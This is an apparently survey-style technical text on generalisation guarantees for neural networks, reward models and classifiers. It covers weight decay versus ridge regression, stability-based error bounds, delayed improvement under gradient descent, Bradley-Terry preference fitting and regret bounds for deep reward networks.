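| Target examples | From scratch | Refit, θ = 10° | Refit, θ = 30° | Refit, θ = 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 450 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
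| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The refit beats training from scratch for angles up to about 64° with 100 examples, but only up to about 11° with 1,000. Training from scratch has no penalty in this comparison, so it does worse than it could with one when n is close to d.

The angle θ depends on the tasks, and the engineer can't determine it from the inputs. Tahir and colleagues prove that standard measures of the distance between the source and target datasets need not predict whether transfer will help. Whether it helps depends on how well the learned features can represent the target function, and their experiments with non-linear networks show the same pattern.

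Pretraining can preserve directions other than the source direction. Tahir and colleagues find total collapse because they take the limit of very small initial weights. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) also analyses deep linear networks, but varies the strength of feature learning. In that model, feature learning during pretraining always improves the later refit when source data are plentiful. A language model pretrained on varied text must learn many features, so a reward or safety label is more likely to be close to a linear function of them. If it isn't, collecting more labels for the last layer won't remove the remaining error.

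## Weight decay and complexity control in non-linear networks

Weight decay adds λ times the squared norm of the weights to the loss, as ridge regression does. But when a network learns its features, the loss has many minima, and the penalty doesn't make the solution unique. The penalty also favours a different kind of function than ridge does. Some guarantees about performance on new data still hold, but they depend on which minimum training reaches.

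### A network with one unit

Ridge has a single minimum because its objective curves upwards everywhere. A network's loss can curve downwards by more than the penalty curves upwards. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, give an example small enough to solve by hand. A single ReLU unit receives the input 1, multiplies it by an incoming weight w and then by an outgoing weight a. While w is positive, the objective is

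½(aw − y)² + (λ/2)(a² + w²).

If y is above λ, there is a minimum at a = w = √(y − λ), where the network predicts y − λ. With y = 3 and λ = 1, it predicts 2. But if w starts negative, the unit stays inactive, gradient descent shrinks both weights towards 0, and the network predicts 0. Ridge regression on the same example predicts 1.5 whatever its initial weight.

The penalty also shrinks the network's prediction differently from ridge. Ridge divides the label by 1 + λ, while the network subtracts λ from a positive label and predicts 0 if the label is below λ, which is exactly the effect of an absolute-value penalty.

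### Why the squared penalty acts like an absolute-value penalty

A two-layer ReLU network with many units computes

f(x) = Σ aⱼ max(wⱼ·x, 0).

Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves f unchanged but changes the penalty. The cheapest split makes |a| equal to the length of w, and the unit's penalty (λ/2)(a² + ‖w‖²) then equals λ|a|‖w‖. Every minimum has this split, because otherwise rescaling the unit would lower the objective. Let v = a‖w‖ be the unit's coefficient and u = w/‖w‖ its direction. At any minimum the objective equals

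(1/2n) Σᵢ (Σⱼ vⱼ max(uⱼ·xᵢ, 0) − yᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |vⱼ|.

Behnam Neyshabur, Ryota Tomioka and Nathan Srebro pointed out in 2014 that a squared penalty on all the weights is equivalent to an absolute-value penalty on whole units.

The table compares the two penalties at λ = 0.1, assuming that no two units are active on the same input and that each unit's direction stays fixed. In the ridge column, the penalty is on v² instead of |v|.

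| Unit's mean squared output | Coefficient without a penalty | With ridge | With weight decay on both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 1.82 | 10 |

A unit that outputs 1 on a kind of attack that makes up 1% of the training data, and 0 on everything else, has a mean squared output of 0.01. If the unit's coefficient is 1, ridge keeps 9% of it, while weight decay on both layers removes the unit. Weight decay keeps far more of the coefficient than ridge does if the coefficient is 20.

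For one-dimensional inputs, a ridge penalty on the last layer amounts to a penalty on the fitted curve's squared second derivative when the hidden layer is fixed, as in the networks of Heiss and colleagues. Pedro Savarese and colleagues proved in 2019 that training both layers replaces this with a penalty on the total absolute second derivative, apart from a term for the slopes at the two ends. Their result assumes unlimited width and no penalty on the units' thresholds. Suppose a curve's slope rises steadily from 0 to 1 over an interval of width h. The squared penalty is 1/h, which is 1 for a gradual bend with h = 1 and 100 for a sharp one with h = 0.01. The absolute penalty is 1 in both cases, so it does not favour the gradual bend.

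Networks that fit the training data with the smallest possible weight-decay penalty may still make different predictions at new inputs. Take the training points (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0.5) and (2, 1.5). One network computes max(x − 0.5, 0), which bends once. Another computes half of max(x, 0) plus half of max(x − 1, 0), which bends twice. Both pass through all four points with the smallest possible penalty, but at x = 0.5 the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 0.25. A kernel method, in contrast, has only one minimum-norm solution, so it gives a single prediction at every input.

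Weight decay differs more from ridge as depth increases. If an input passes through a chain of L weights whose product is v, the smallest squared penalty that gives this product is (λL/2)|v|^(2/L). For three layers this is 1.5λ|v|^(2/3), which isn't convex.

### Why capacity bounds are too loose

A capacity bound limits the gap between training error and error on new data for every function in a class at once, so it holds whichever function training picks. The usual measure of capacity is Rademacher complexity, the average correlation between random ±1 signs and the function in the class that matches them best. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

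new error ≤ training error + 2R + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where R is the Rademacher complexity of the losses.

For two-layer ReLU networks, weight decay limits R. If the absolute coefficients add up to at most B, the inputs have length at most 1 and the loss has slope at most 1, then R is at most 2B/√n, however many units the network has. Kharel and colleagues prove that, if no unit is exactly at its threshold for any training input, the penalised objective at any stationary point is at most the loss with all weights set to zero. If that loss is 0.5 and λ = 0.01, B is at most 0.5/0.01 = 50.

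With 10,000 examples, the bound on 2R is then 2, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take 4 million examples. If an engineer measures B after training and finds that it is 5, the bound with 10,000 examples is 0.2, which is more informative but still large for a model with an error of a few per cent.

The guarantees are weaker for deeper networks. In 2017, Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky proved a bound for classifiers that grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms divided by the margin. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch its input. With 20 layers of spectral norm 2, the product is about a million, and dividing by √n for a million examples still leaves a factor of about 1,000. Wei and colleagues' margin argument didn't have this problem because their network had two layers and a margin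 that didn't depend on the number of inputs.

Some of the difficulty comes from bounding a whole class of networks, not from the constants. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image networks can fit random labels. If the class includes, for every labelling of the training set, a network that reproduces it, the bound on the error rate is at least 1. Zhao notes that such bounds can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly. In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter constructed problems in which gradient descent finds good classifiers but every bound of this type is nearly useless, even one restricted to the classifiers that gradient descent finds.

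Restricting the class to flat minima, where the loss curves little, doesn't guarantee a good rate either. Kharel and colleagues cite a 2025 bound for flat ReLU solutions in which the gap falls only as n^(−1/(2d+4)) for n examples with d-dimensional inputs. With d = 10 and a million examples, this factor is still 0.56.

Some error bounds for networks are useful. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained bounds below 25% for networks with random noise in their weights, on a simple image task where the true error was around 3%. They did this by optimising the bound for the particular solution instead of the whole class.

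### An effective dimension for the trained network

Kharel and colleagues also bound the error of one particular solution. They do so through stability, by measuring how much the fitted predictions change when one training label changes. Their setting is ridge-regularised non-linear least squares, with objective

(1/2n) Σ (f(xᵢ; θ) − Yᵢ)² + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

For a linear model this is half the ridge objective, so the same weights minimise it. The inputs are fixed, and each label is f*(xᵢ) plus independent noise, where f* can be any function. The network may have far more weights than training examples. Training must end at a nondegenerate local minimum θ̂, where the gradient is zero and the objective curves upwards in every direction. Error on new data means half the mean squared error on fresh labels for the same inputs.

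The result depends on three matrices, all computed at the end of training:

- Ĝ = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the output for xᵢ with respect to the weights. These are the features behind the NTK, but computed at the trained weights instead of the initial ones.
- Δ = (1/n) Σ rᵢ∇²f(xᵢ; θ̂), where rᵢ is the residual on example i and ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. Kharel and colleagues call this the residual curvature.
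- H = Ĝ + Δ + λI, the matrix of second derivatives of the whole objective.

The effective dimension of the trained network is

d_eff = tr((H⁻¹Ĝ)²),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Ĝ contains the directions in the weights that affect the predictions on the training inputs, and H⁻¹ measures how far the solution moves along each of them when a label changes. In a linear model the second derivatives are zero, so Δ vanishes and H is Ĝ + λI. The formula then becomes Σ(μ/(μ + λ))², which is the effective dimension of ridge.

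### The stability theorem and its proof

Noise is α-strongly log-concave if the negative logarithm of its density has a second derivative of at least α everywhere. For Gaussian noise of variance σ², α is 1/σ². Let θ̂⁽ⁱ⁾ be the solution after replacing label i with a fresh draw. Theorem 3 of Kharel and colleagues states that

(1/n) Σ E[(f(xᵢ; θ̂) − f(xᵢ; θ̂⁽ⁱ⁾))²] ≤ 4E[d_eff] / (αn).

The proof has four steps.

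1. Replacing one label with an independent copy doesn't change the distribution of the dataset. The predictions before and after the swap therefore have the same mean, and their expected squared difference is at most four times the variance of one prediction.
2. The Brascamp-Lieb inequality bounds the variance of any smooth function of the labels by 1/α times its expected squared gradient. The remaining task is to find how fast a prediction changes with each label.
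3. The gradient of the objective is zero at θ̂, and it stays zero as label k changes slightly, so θ̂ must move at the rate H⁻¹gₖ/n. The prediction at xⱼ then changes at the rate gⱼᵀH⁻¹gₖ/n. For ridge with j = k, this rate is the leverage.
4. Squaring these rates, adding them over k and averaging over j gives exactly d_eff/n. Multiplying by 4/α completes the proof.

Corollary 4 turns stability into a bound on error. The model fitted without label i has never seen it, so its error on that label is an honest test error. The expected gap between test and training error is therefore the average difference between the errors of θ̂⁽ⁱ⁾ and θ̂ on label i. Expanding the square and applying Theorem 3 gives

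E[gap] ≤ √(8RD / (αn)) + 2D / (αn),

where R is now the expected training loss and D the expected effective dimension.

Suppose the training loss is 0.05, the effective dimension is 20, α is 10 and there are 2,000 examples. The square-root term is √(8 × 0.05 × 20 / 20,000) = 0.02 and the other term is 0.002, so the expected gap is at most 0.022, and the calculation doesn't use the number of weights. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 0.1, the noise alone would produce a training loss of about 0.05.

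For Gaussian noise, we can check how tight the bound is. On average, half the squared error is larger on a fresh label than on the training label by the covariance between the training label and the prediction. Kharel and colleagues note that these covariances add up to σ²E[tr(H⁻¹Ĝ)], so the average gap is exactly this sum divided by n. In unpenalised linear regression with 20 features, σ² = 0.1 and n = 2,000, the trace is 20 and the gap is 0.1 × 20 / 2,000 = 0.001, while the bound is 22 times larger.

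Some of this looseness is unavoidable if we know only d_eff. With an effective dimension of 20, the trace could also be as large as √(2,000 × 20) = 200, spread over many weakly fitted directions, and the gap would then be 0.01. An engineer who can compute H⁻¹Ĝ and trusts the Gaussian assumption should use the trace instead.

The bound penalises networks that fit every label. If a network reproduces its labels whatever the noise, each prediction moves one for one with its own label, so d_eff equals n. The second term is then 2/α, or 0.2 in this example, while the true gap is 0.1.

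### Curvature in ReLU networks

The residual curvature can't vanish in a ReLU network with weight decay. If multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by cᵏ, Kharel and colleagues prove that any nonzero solution satisfies

Δθ̂ = −(k − 1)λθ̂.

For a two-layer network without thresholds, k is 2, so the residual curvature along θ̂ is −λ, which exactly cancels the curvature of the penalty. This direction therefore counts as a full dimension in d_eff, however large λ is, which is why the one-unit network has d_eff = 1. When the label changes, that network's prediction, y − λ, changes by the same amount, while the ridge prediction changes by only 1/(1 + λ) times as much.

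In deeper networks the curvature outweighs the penalty. Suppose we fit a chain of three weights to a single label of 1.3, with λ = 0.3. The prediction is 1, and a small increase in the label raises it by 1.11 times that increase. Weight decay has shrunk the prediction but made it more sensitive to label noise than an unpenalised fit would be.

Kharel and colleagues define γ as the smallest ratio of the objective's actual curvature to the ridge curvature Ĝ + λI among the directions that affect predictions. They prove that d_eff is at most the ridge effective dimension of Ĝ divided by γ². When γ is 0.5, this bound is four times the ridge effective dimension.

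The ridge effective dimension of Ĝ is small if the gradients gᵢ form a few tight clusters. If K balls of radius ε contain all the gradients, the effective dimension is at most K + ε²/λ, which is 32.5 for 30 balls of radius 0.05 and λ = 0.001. Within a region of input space where the same ReLU units are on, the gradient of a two-layer network is a linear function of the input, so nearby inputs in the same region have similar gradients. If the inputs lie on an m-dimensional surface, the bound depends on m and the number of regions that contain data, instead of the number of weights. With m = 4, lowering λ a thousandfold raises the part of the bound that depends on λ only a hundredfold, if everything else stays the same.

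### What the experiments measured

All the networks in Kharel and colleagues' experiments have one hidden ReLU layer and train on squared loss with weight decay. In the main synthetic test, 4,096 inputs lie on a four-dimensional surface in 100 dimensions and the network has 51,712 weights. Training reduced the median ridge effective dimension of the gradients from 12.6 to 3.52 across ten random seeds.

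Both figures use a penalty of about 0.01, whereas training used 0.02/512, or about 0.00004. The larger value is a scale chosen for the analysis, and the effective dimension grows as the scale shrinks. At a scale of 0.0003, it was 36.7 on the same type of task, and the bound from clusters was 598. Curvature would also be a problem at a smaller scale, because the simplest comparison with ridge requires a penalty larger than the norm of Δ, and for these networks that norm is never smaller than the training penalty.

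Kharel and colleagues then put the effective dimension at the analysis scale into the formula of Corollary 4, with α set to 1. They compared the resulting score with the gap measured on held-out data. The table gives medians over five seeds.

| Data | Training examples | Effective dimension | Held-out gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 4-dimensional | 512 | 176 | 0.553 | 1.182 |
| Synthetic, 4-dimensional | 1,024 | 191 | 0.340 | 0.904 |
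| Synthetic, 8-dimensional | 1,024 | 321 | 0.612 | 1.008 |
| Synthetic, 8-dimensional | 2,048 | 345 | 0.472 | 0.768 |
| California house prices | 2,048 | 30.1 | 0.047 | 0.137 |
| Wine quality | 2,048 | 76.8 | 0.156 | 0.291 |

The score is about 1.6 to 3 times the gap, and on each type of synthetic data it falls as the gap falls. In a separate set of runs on superconductor data, the score was 0.204, about six times the gap of 0.032.

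These results are weaker evidence for the theorem than they look. The held-out data have new inputs, while the theorem covers only new labels for old inputs. The comparison also depends heavily on the choice of α. If the synthetic labels had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in another of the paper's experiments, α would be 100 and the score in the top row would fall to about 0.06, far below the measured gap of 0.553. Most of the gap would then come from the new inputs.

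Another experiment tested the formula for how the solution moves when a label changes. Kharel and colleagues trained a network with 220 weights on 64 examples, then gradually changed one label in each of 24 trials, refitting at each step. The formula matched the refitted predictions almost exactly in 13 trials, but in six of those the network had stopped at a point with some downward curvature, so it wasn't at a minimum. In the other 11 trials the formula failed the paper's accuracy tests, with a median relative error of 36%. So the theorem's conditions held cleanly in seven of the 24 trials, in a tiny network trained with unusual care. However, retraining from scratch gave nearly the same predictions as refitting step by step in every trial.

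### Where the theorem stops

The theorem requires the learning procedure to respond smoothly to its labels. Kharel and colleagues show why with a model that has one weight, f(θ) = θ + 2 sin θ, and one training label. For labels between 3.83 and 8.74, the training loss has two strict local minima, one where the model predicts 3.83 and one where it predicts 8.74. Suppose the procedure picks the first minimum for labels below 6.28 and the second otherwise. At each minimum, a small change in the label leaves the prediction unchanged, so d_eff is zero. Yet the squared difference between the predictions from two independent labels averages 12, because the procedure sometimes jumps from one minimum to the other. Non-linear probes that vary with their random start, like those of Kramár and colleagues, have many minima, so their predictions can jump in the same way.

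The other conditions are also restrictive:

- Fixed inputs. The bound covers new labels for prompts already in the training set, whereas overseers need scores for new prompts.
- Squared loss. An appendix extends the stability bound to other smooth losses by weighting the gradients, but the constants depend on how sharply the loss curves.
- Strongly log-concave noise. This excludes noise with heavy tails. Kharel and colleagues can relax the condition to any noise for which a function's variance is at most a constant times its expected squared slope. Labels that take only a few values, such as preferences between two answers, don't satisfy even this version.
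- Averages over datasets. R and D are expected values over the label noise, and an engineer with one dataset has one draw of each.

Like the leave-one-out error, the gap can't reveal a mistake that all the labels share.

### Gradient descent with weight decay over time

Kharel and colleagues take a local minimum as given. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, ask whether gradient descent with weight decay reaches a good solution and how the error on new data changes along the way. They study networks in which each layer adds its output to that of the layer before, as transformers do, trained on squared loss. Their convergence theorem has five main conditions:

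- The training inputs have a joint probability density. They needn't be independent.
- The layers are smooth (real-analytic) functions, which excludes ReLU, and at least one layer has more weights than the number of examples times the number of outputs.
- The loss has zero gradient when all weights are zero, and another condition on its gradient prevents the weights from running off to infinity.
- λ and the step size η are below limits that depend on the loss.
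- The set of weights that fit the training data perfectly separates the starting point from a small ball around zero, so that any continuous path from one to the other must cross it.

Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, and the last condition ensures that they pass a perfect fit on the way. Wang and colleagues prove that under these conditions, for some period, the training loss is at most of order η² and its gradient at most of order η.

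The separation condition is very restrictive. A set that divides a space of p dimensions must have p − 1 dimensions, just as dividing a room takes a surface and not a thread. Fitting N labels exactly imposes N equations, so the perfect fits normally form a set of p − N dimensions, which is too few to divide the space when there are two or more labels. If the labels contain Gaussian noise, as the paper assumes elsewhere, Sard's theorem implies that this holds with probability 1. The convergence theorem therefore covers little beyond a single training label or special noise-free cases. Much of the analysis of new data doesn't depend on the theorem, provided that we take the period of low training loss as an observed fact.

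That analysis divides the input space into cells, one around each training input. The mean squared error on new inputs is at most the sum of three terms:

- The data error measures how well each noisy training label stands for the true function across its cell.
- The optimisation error is the network's error on the training labels, weighted by the share of real inputs in each cell.
- The prediction variation error measures how much the network's output varies within a cell.

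The weights in the optimisation error matter when the training data don't reflect actual use. With 1,000 examples, each has a weight of 0.001 in the ordinary training loss. If one of them is the only example of a kind of request that makes up 5% of real traffic, its error counts 50 times more in use than in training. Wang and colleagues suggest reweighting the loss to match actual use.

The sum is a weak numerical guarantee. Each cell relies on one noisy label, so the bound on the data error never falls below six times the noise variance, however many examples there are. With a noise variance of 0.1, that minimum is 0.6, whereas an unpenalised linear fit with 20 features and 2,000 examples has a variance of 0.001.

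### Why improvement can come late

The prediction variation error offers an explanation of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time and then improves, often abruptly. Wang and colleagues prove that their bound on the variation shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ηλ at every step, down to a floor with three parts. The first depends on the training gradient divided by λ, and the second on the penalised objective at the start of the period. The third measures how far the layers are from being homogeneous, meaning that rescaling a layer's weights or inputs rescales its output by a fixed power.

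With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the shrinking part of the bound takes about 115,000 steps to fall tenfold. Fitting the training data may take far fewer steps, in which case the training loss is low while the error on new data is still high. A larger step size shortens this delay only to a limited extent, because it also raises part of the floor: the training gradient is of order η, so it contributes a term of order η/λ. Wang and colleagues' sufficient condition for delayed improvement is that all three parts of the floor are small and the weights stay near a perfect fit for long enough.

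This explains a delay but not an abrupt improvement, since the bound falls smoothly. The variation can't disappear, because a continuous network that predicts different labels in neighbouring cells has to change its output somewhere inside them.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that deeper layers may start to improve later, because one part of the floor grows with depth. But the shrinkage rate in the same bound also grows with depth, which works in the opposite direction. They present these links to layers and grokking as qualitative mechanisms, not as predictions for a particular network.

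Few reward models train long enough for this mechanism to matter. Lambert describes training for a single pass over the data. With 100,000 comparisons in batches of 64, one pass takes about 1,600 steps, and at the step size and penalty above, the shrinking part of the bound would fall by only 3%.

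## Training on preferences and class labels instead of numbers

Most of the guarantees above are for squared loss on numerical labels. Reward models and classifiers usually learn from preferences and class labels with a logistic loss. Even with fixed features and a linear score, this loss has no closed-form solution, so every exact result that depends on one no longer holds. With a positive penalty, this linear case still has a single minimum and the stability bound still holds.

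### Fitting a linear reward to comparisons

Suppose the reward is w·φ, where φ lists fixed features of a prompt and an answer. For comparison i, let dᵢ be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model gives the observed choice the probability pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−w·dᵢ)), so the penalised objective is

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ln(1 + e^(−w·dᵢ)) + λ‖w‖².

Its gradient is −(1/n) Σ (1 − pᵢ)dᵢ + 2λw, and its matrix of second derivatives is

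(1/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)dᵢdᵢᵀ + 2λI.

No term in the sum curves downwards in any direction, so the objective is convex, and a positive λ gives it exactly one minimum. But setting the gradient to zero doesn't produce a formula for w, because w also appears in the exponential inside each pᵢ.

The standard method solves a series of ridge problems instead. Near the current weights the logistic loss is close to a parabola, and minimising that parabola is a weighted least-squares problem. Each round has three steps:

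1. Compute the current score gap w·dᵢ and probability pᵢ for every comparison.
2. Give comparison i the weight pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and the target zᵢ, which is the current gap plus 1/pᵢ.
3. Replace w with the minimiser of (1/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(w·dᵢ − zᵢ)² + 2λ‖w‖².

If w starts at 0, every probability is 0.5, every weight is 0.25 and every target is 2. The first round is therefore an ordinary ridge regression with the label 2 for every comparison and a penalty of 8λ. Later rounds correct this first estimate. Suppose there is one feature, the two answers always differ by 1 on it, and people choose the answer with the higher value in three comparisons out of four. Without a penalty, w goes from 0 to 1, then 1.096, then 1.0986, which is ln 3 to four decimals, the gap at which the model predicts 75%. On harder data a full step can overshoot, so software shortens the step if the objective rises.

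The stability bound of Bousquet and Elisseeff is easier to apply here than for ridge, because the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1, whereas the slope of the squared loss depends on how large the predictions get. If no difference dᵢ is longer than 1, then β is at most 1/(2λn). With 10,000 comparisons, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the gap between training loss and loss on new pairs is at most 0.28. This bound is loose but still informative, since a model that gives every pair 50% has a loss of 0.69.

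The leave-one-out identity becomes an approximation. Its leverage formula applies to the weighted ridge problem in the last round, but removing a comparison also changes the weights and targets of the others. The Gaussian distribution of the model's weights is also only approximate, for the same reason.

### Confident comparisons constrain the weights little

In ridge regression, the curvature an example adds depends only on its input. In the Bradley-Terry model, it also depends on the score gap, through p(1 − p). The table shows how many comparisons it takes to estimate a single gap with a standard error of 0.2, using the Gaussian approximation.

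| True score gap | Probability of preferring the better answer | Curvature p(1 − p) | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 553 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 3,760 |

One comparison between evenly matched answers constrains the weights as much as 38 comparisons between answers with a gap of 5. The approximation is also poor at large gaps. With 100 comparisons at a gap of 5, there is a 51% chance that nobody picks the worse answer, which makes the unpenalised estimate of the gap infinite.

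Clear preferences quickly establish which answer is better, but they leave the size of the advantage poorly determined. This matters because reinforcement learning uses the size of a reward as well as its sign.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Preference probabilities depend only on score differences, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change them. In a linear model, any feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value for both answers, so it cancels in dᵢ. The data contain no information about its weight, which the penalty sets to zero. A neural reward model has no such rule, so the offset for each prompt depends on the pretrained weights and the path of training. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore doesn't justify using one score threshold to filter answers to different prompts.

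The other gap concerns the scale of the weights. If the data are separable, some weight vector gives the chosen answer the higher score in every comparison. Multiplying that vector by 10 raises the probability of every chosen answer, so without a penalty the loss has no minimum and the weights keep growing throughout training. With a single comparison, one feature and d = 1, gradient flow from zero reaches a weight of 6.9 after 1,000 units of time and 13.8 after a million. Daniel Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that the direction of the weights still converges to the one with the largest margin. The model's preferences between answers therefore settle, but its stated confidence keeps changing.

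Data are often separable when there are many features. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting result implies that even choices made by coin flip are more likely than not to be separable until the number of comparisons reaches about twice the number of features. For a linear reward on the 5,376 numbers in Gemma 3's hidden states, that is 10,752 comparisons.

Adding a penalty gives the loss a minimum again, but the strength of the penalty determines how confident the model is. In the example with one comparison, the same data give a probability of 94% with λ = 0.01 and 99% with λ = 0.001.

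### Squared loss on class labels

An engineer can also code the class labels as +1 and −1 and fit a classifier by ridge regression. The function that minimises the expected squared loss is 2p − 1, where p is the true probability of the positive class, and its sign gives the best possible decision for every input. Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe proved in 2006 that the excess error rate of such a classifier is at most the square root of its excess squared error. If a ridge theorem guarantees an excess squared error of at most 0.01, the classifier's error rate is at most 10 percentage points above the best possible.

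The squared loss also penalises scores that are too high. With a label of 1, a score of 3 has the same loss as a score of −1. The scores aren't valid probabilities either, since nothing keeps them between −1 and 1.

With preferences, the score gap that least squares fits between two answers also depends on which pairs people compare. Suppose the true scores are 5.5 for answer A, 5 for answer B and 0 for answer C. The average ±1 label is then 0.992 for A against C and 0.987 for B against C. If people compare A and B only with C, least squares puts A ahead of B by 0.005, whereas a direct comparison of A with B would give an average label of 0.245. The logistic fit recovers the true gap of 0.5 with unlimited data, but it needs a great many comparisons when the scores of the compared answers differ by 5 or more.

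For neural classifiers the evidence is mostly empirical. In 2020, Like Hui and Mikhail Belkin compared squared loss with cross-entropy on standard language, speech and image benchmarks, using training settings that earlier work had tuned for cross-entropy. Squared loss did better in most of the language and speech experiments, and cross-entropy did slightly better on images. Tianyang Hu and colleagues later found similar accuracy for the two losses, with some advantage for squared loss in robustness and calibration. Simon Kornblith and colleagues reported in 2021 that squared error and several other alternatives to plain cross-entropy improved accuracy on the ImageNet image benchmark, but that linear classifiers trained on those networks' frozen features did worse on new tasks. None of these experiments involved training a reward model on preference pairs.

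A theoretical result may explain why the losses so often agree. Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues showed in 2020 that, for linear models with far more features than examples and suitably spread inputs, the largest-margin classifier is identical to the minimum-norm least-squares fit. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the largest-margin classifier, so in this setting it leads to the same decisions as least squares.

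### Error bounds for a linear reward

In 2023, Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proved that the maximum-likelihood estimate of a linear Bradley-Terry reward converges to the true weights at the rate √(d/n), for d features and n comparisons. The distance is measured along the directions in which the compared answers differ.

By a rough calculation for large n, the average squared error in the estimated gaps is at most about d/(cn), where c is the smallest curvature p(1 − p) in the data. The variance of an unpenalised least-squares fit is σ²d/n, so 1/c takes the place of the noise variance σ². The value of 1/c is 4 if the answers are evenly matched and 150 if the gaps reach 5. With 100 features and 10,000 comparisons, the typical error in a gap is at most about 0.2 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

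The theorem assumes that the true reward is linear in the features, so it covers only estimation error, not the error from features the model lacks.

### A regret bound for deep reward networks

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, drop the linear assumption. They bound the regret, which is the average true reward lost over prompts when the system always chooses the answer with the highest learned score. The input has d dimensions, and the true reward can be any function of it with smoothness β, which is roughly the number of derivatives the function has. The learned reward is a ReLU network of a prescribed width and depth.

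The proof has three stages:

1. The shortfall in expected log-likelihood is at most the sum of an approximation error, which falls as the network grows, and a stochastic error, which rises. The prescribed size balances the two.
2. The curvature of the loss turns that shortfall into a squared error between learned and true rewards, of order N^(−β/(d+2β)) for N comparisons, up to logarithmic factors.
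3. The squared error, raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α), bounds the regret.

The exponent α comes from a margin condition on people's preferences. For any alternative answer, the share of prompts on which the best answer beats it with probability below 0.5 + t must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)). If α = 0.5 and the constant is 2, the best answer can beat a given alternative less than 55% of the time on at most 10% of prompts. Larger values of α mean clearer preferences.

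The regret bound therefore falls as N^(−β/((d+2β)(3−2α))). The table shows how much more data it takes to halve the bound when β = 2 and d = 10, ignoring logarithms.

| Margin exponent α | Exponent of N | Data needed to halve the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no condition) | −1/21 | 2.1 million times as much |
| 0.5 | −1/14 | 16,384 times as much |
| Close to 1 | −1/7 | 128 times as much |

Some of this slowness comes from the proof. In ordinary regression on equally smooth functions, the best achievable squared error falls with the exponent 2β/(d+2β), twice the exponent in stage 2. Luo and colleagues bound the stochastic error uniformly over all networks of the chosen size, which usually makes the exponent smaller by a factor like this.

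The theorem assumes the exact maximiser of the likelihood over all networks of the prescribed size. Gradient descent may not find this maximiser, and Luo and colleagues leave optimisation outside the scope of the paper. The same argument works for a network whose average log-likelihood on the training data is ε below the maximum, with ε added to the bound in stage 1, but an engineer can't measure ε exactly because the maximum is unknown. The prescribed networks are also too large to be practical. With β = 2, d = 10 and 16,384 comparisons, the formulas give a width of about a million units and more than 48,000 layers.

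The bound fits language models poorly for two other reasons. First, it assumes a fixed, finite set of possible answers, and the comparisons must connect all of them. If people compare every pair of k answers equally often, the paper's measure of this coverage is 2/(k − 1). The squared error bound is divided by this measure, so it grows about 50-fold for 100 answers and is useless for the huge number of texts a language model can write. Second, the margin condition fails when the best answer has a near-duplicate, such as the same text with one comma moved, because people then choose between the two almost at random.

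Luo and colleagues ran experiments with 10-dimensional inputs and only two possible answers. As networks got wider and deeper, regret fell, stayed roughly flat over a broad range of sizes, and then rose. Regret on clean test data rose as they replaced more of the preferences with near-ties, in which the first answer wins with a probability between 40% and 60%. This supports the claim that clear preferences help to identify the best answer, even though each one contains little information about the size of the gap between the answers.

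### Bounds that hold for any trained network

Capacity bounds don't need the exact maximiser, because they hold whichever function training finds. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, prove such a bound for reward models in simulated robot control. Their method starts from a small set of labelled comparisons. A learned model of the robot's environment generates more pairs of behaviour, and an ensemble of reward models labels them. The method keeps only the generated pairs on which the ensemble is confident and its members agree. With probability at least 1 − δ,

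expected loss ≤ training loss + ηΩ + 4R + 3√(ln(2/δ) / (2(Nₗ + Nᵤ))).

Here η bounds the share of wrong generated labels, Ω is the largest possible loss on a pair, R is the Rademacher complexity of the reward class, and Nₗ and Nᵤ count the labelled and generated pairs. With 100 labelled pairs, no generated pairs and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.41. Adding 10,000 generated pairs lowers it to 0.04, but if 10% of their labels are wrong and Ω is 3, the second term adds 0.3, which cancels most of that reduction.

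The theorem gives no value for R, and the usual estimates of it for deep networks are far too large to be useful. The theorem also assumes that all the pairs come from the distribution used to measure the expected loss. But the generated pairs come from a learned simulator, and the ensemble keeps only the easy ones, so the bound doesn't cover the hard pairs that the ensemble rejects.

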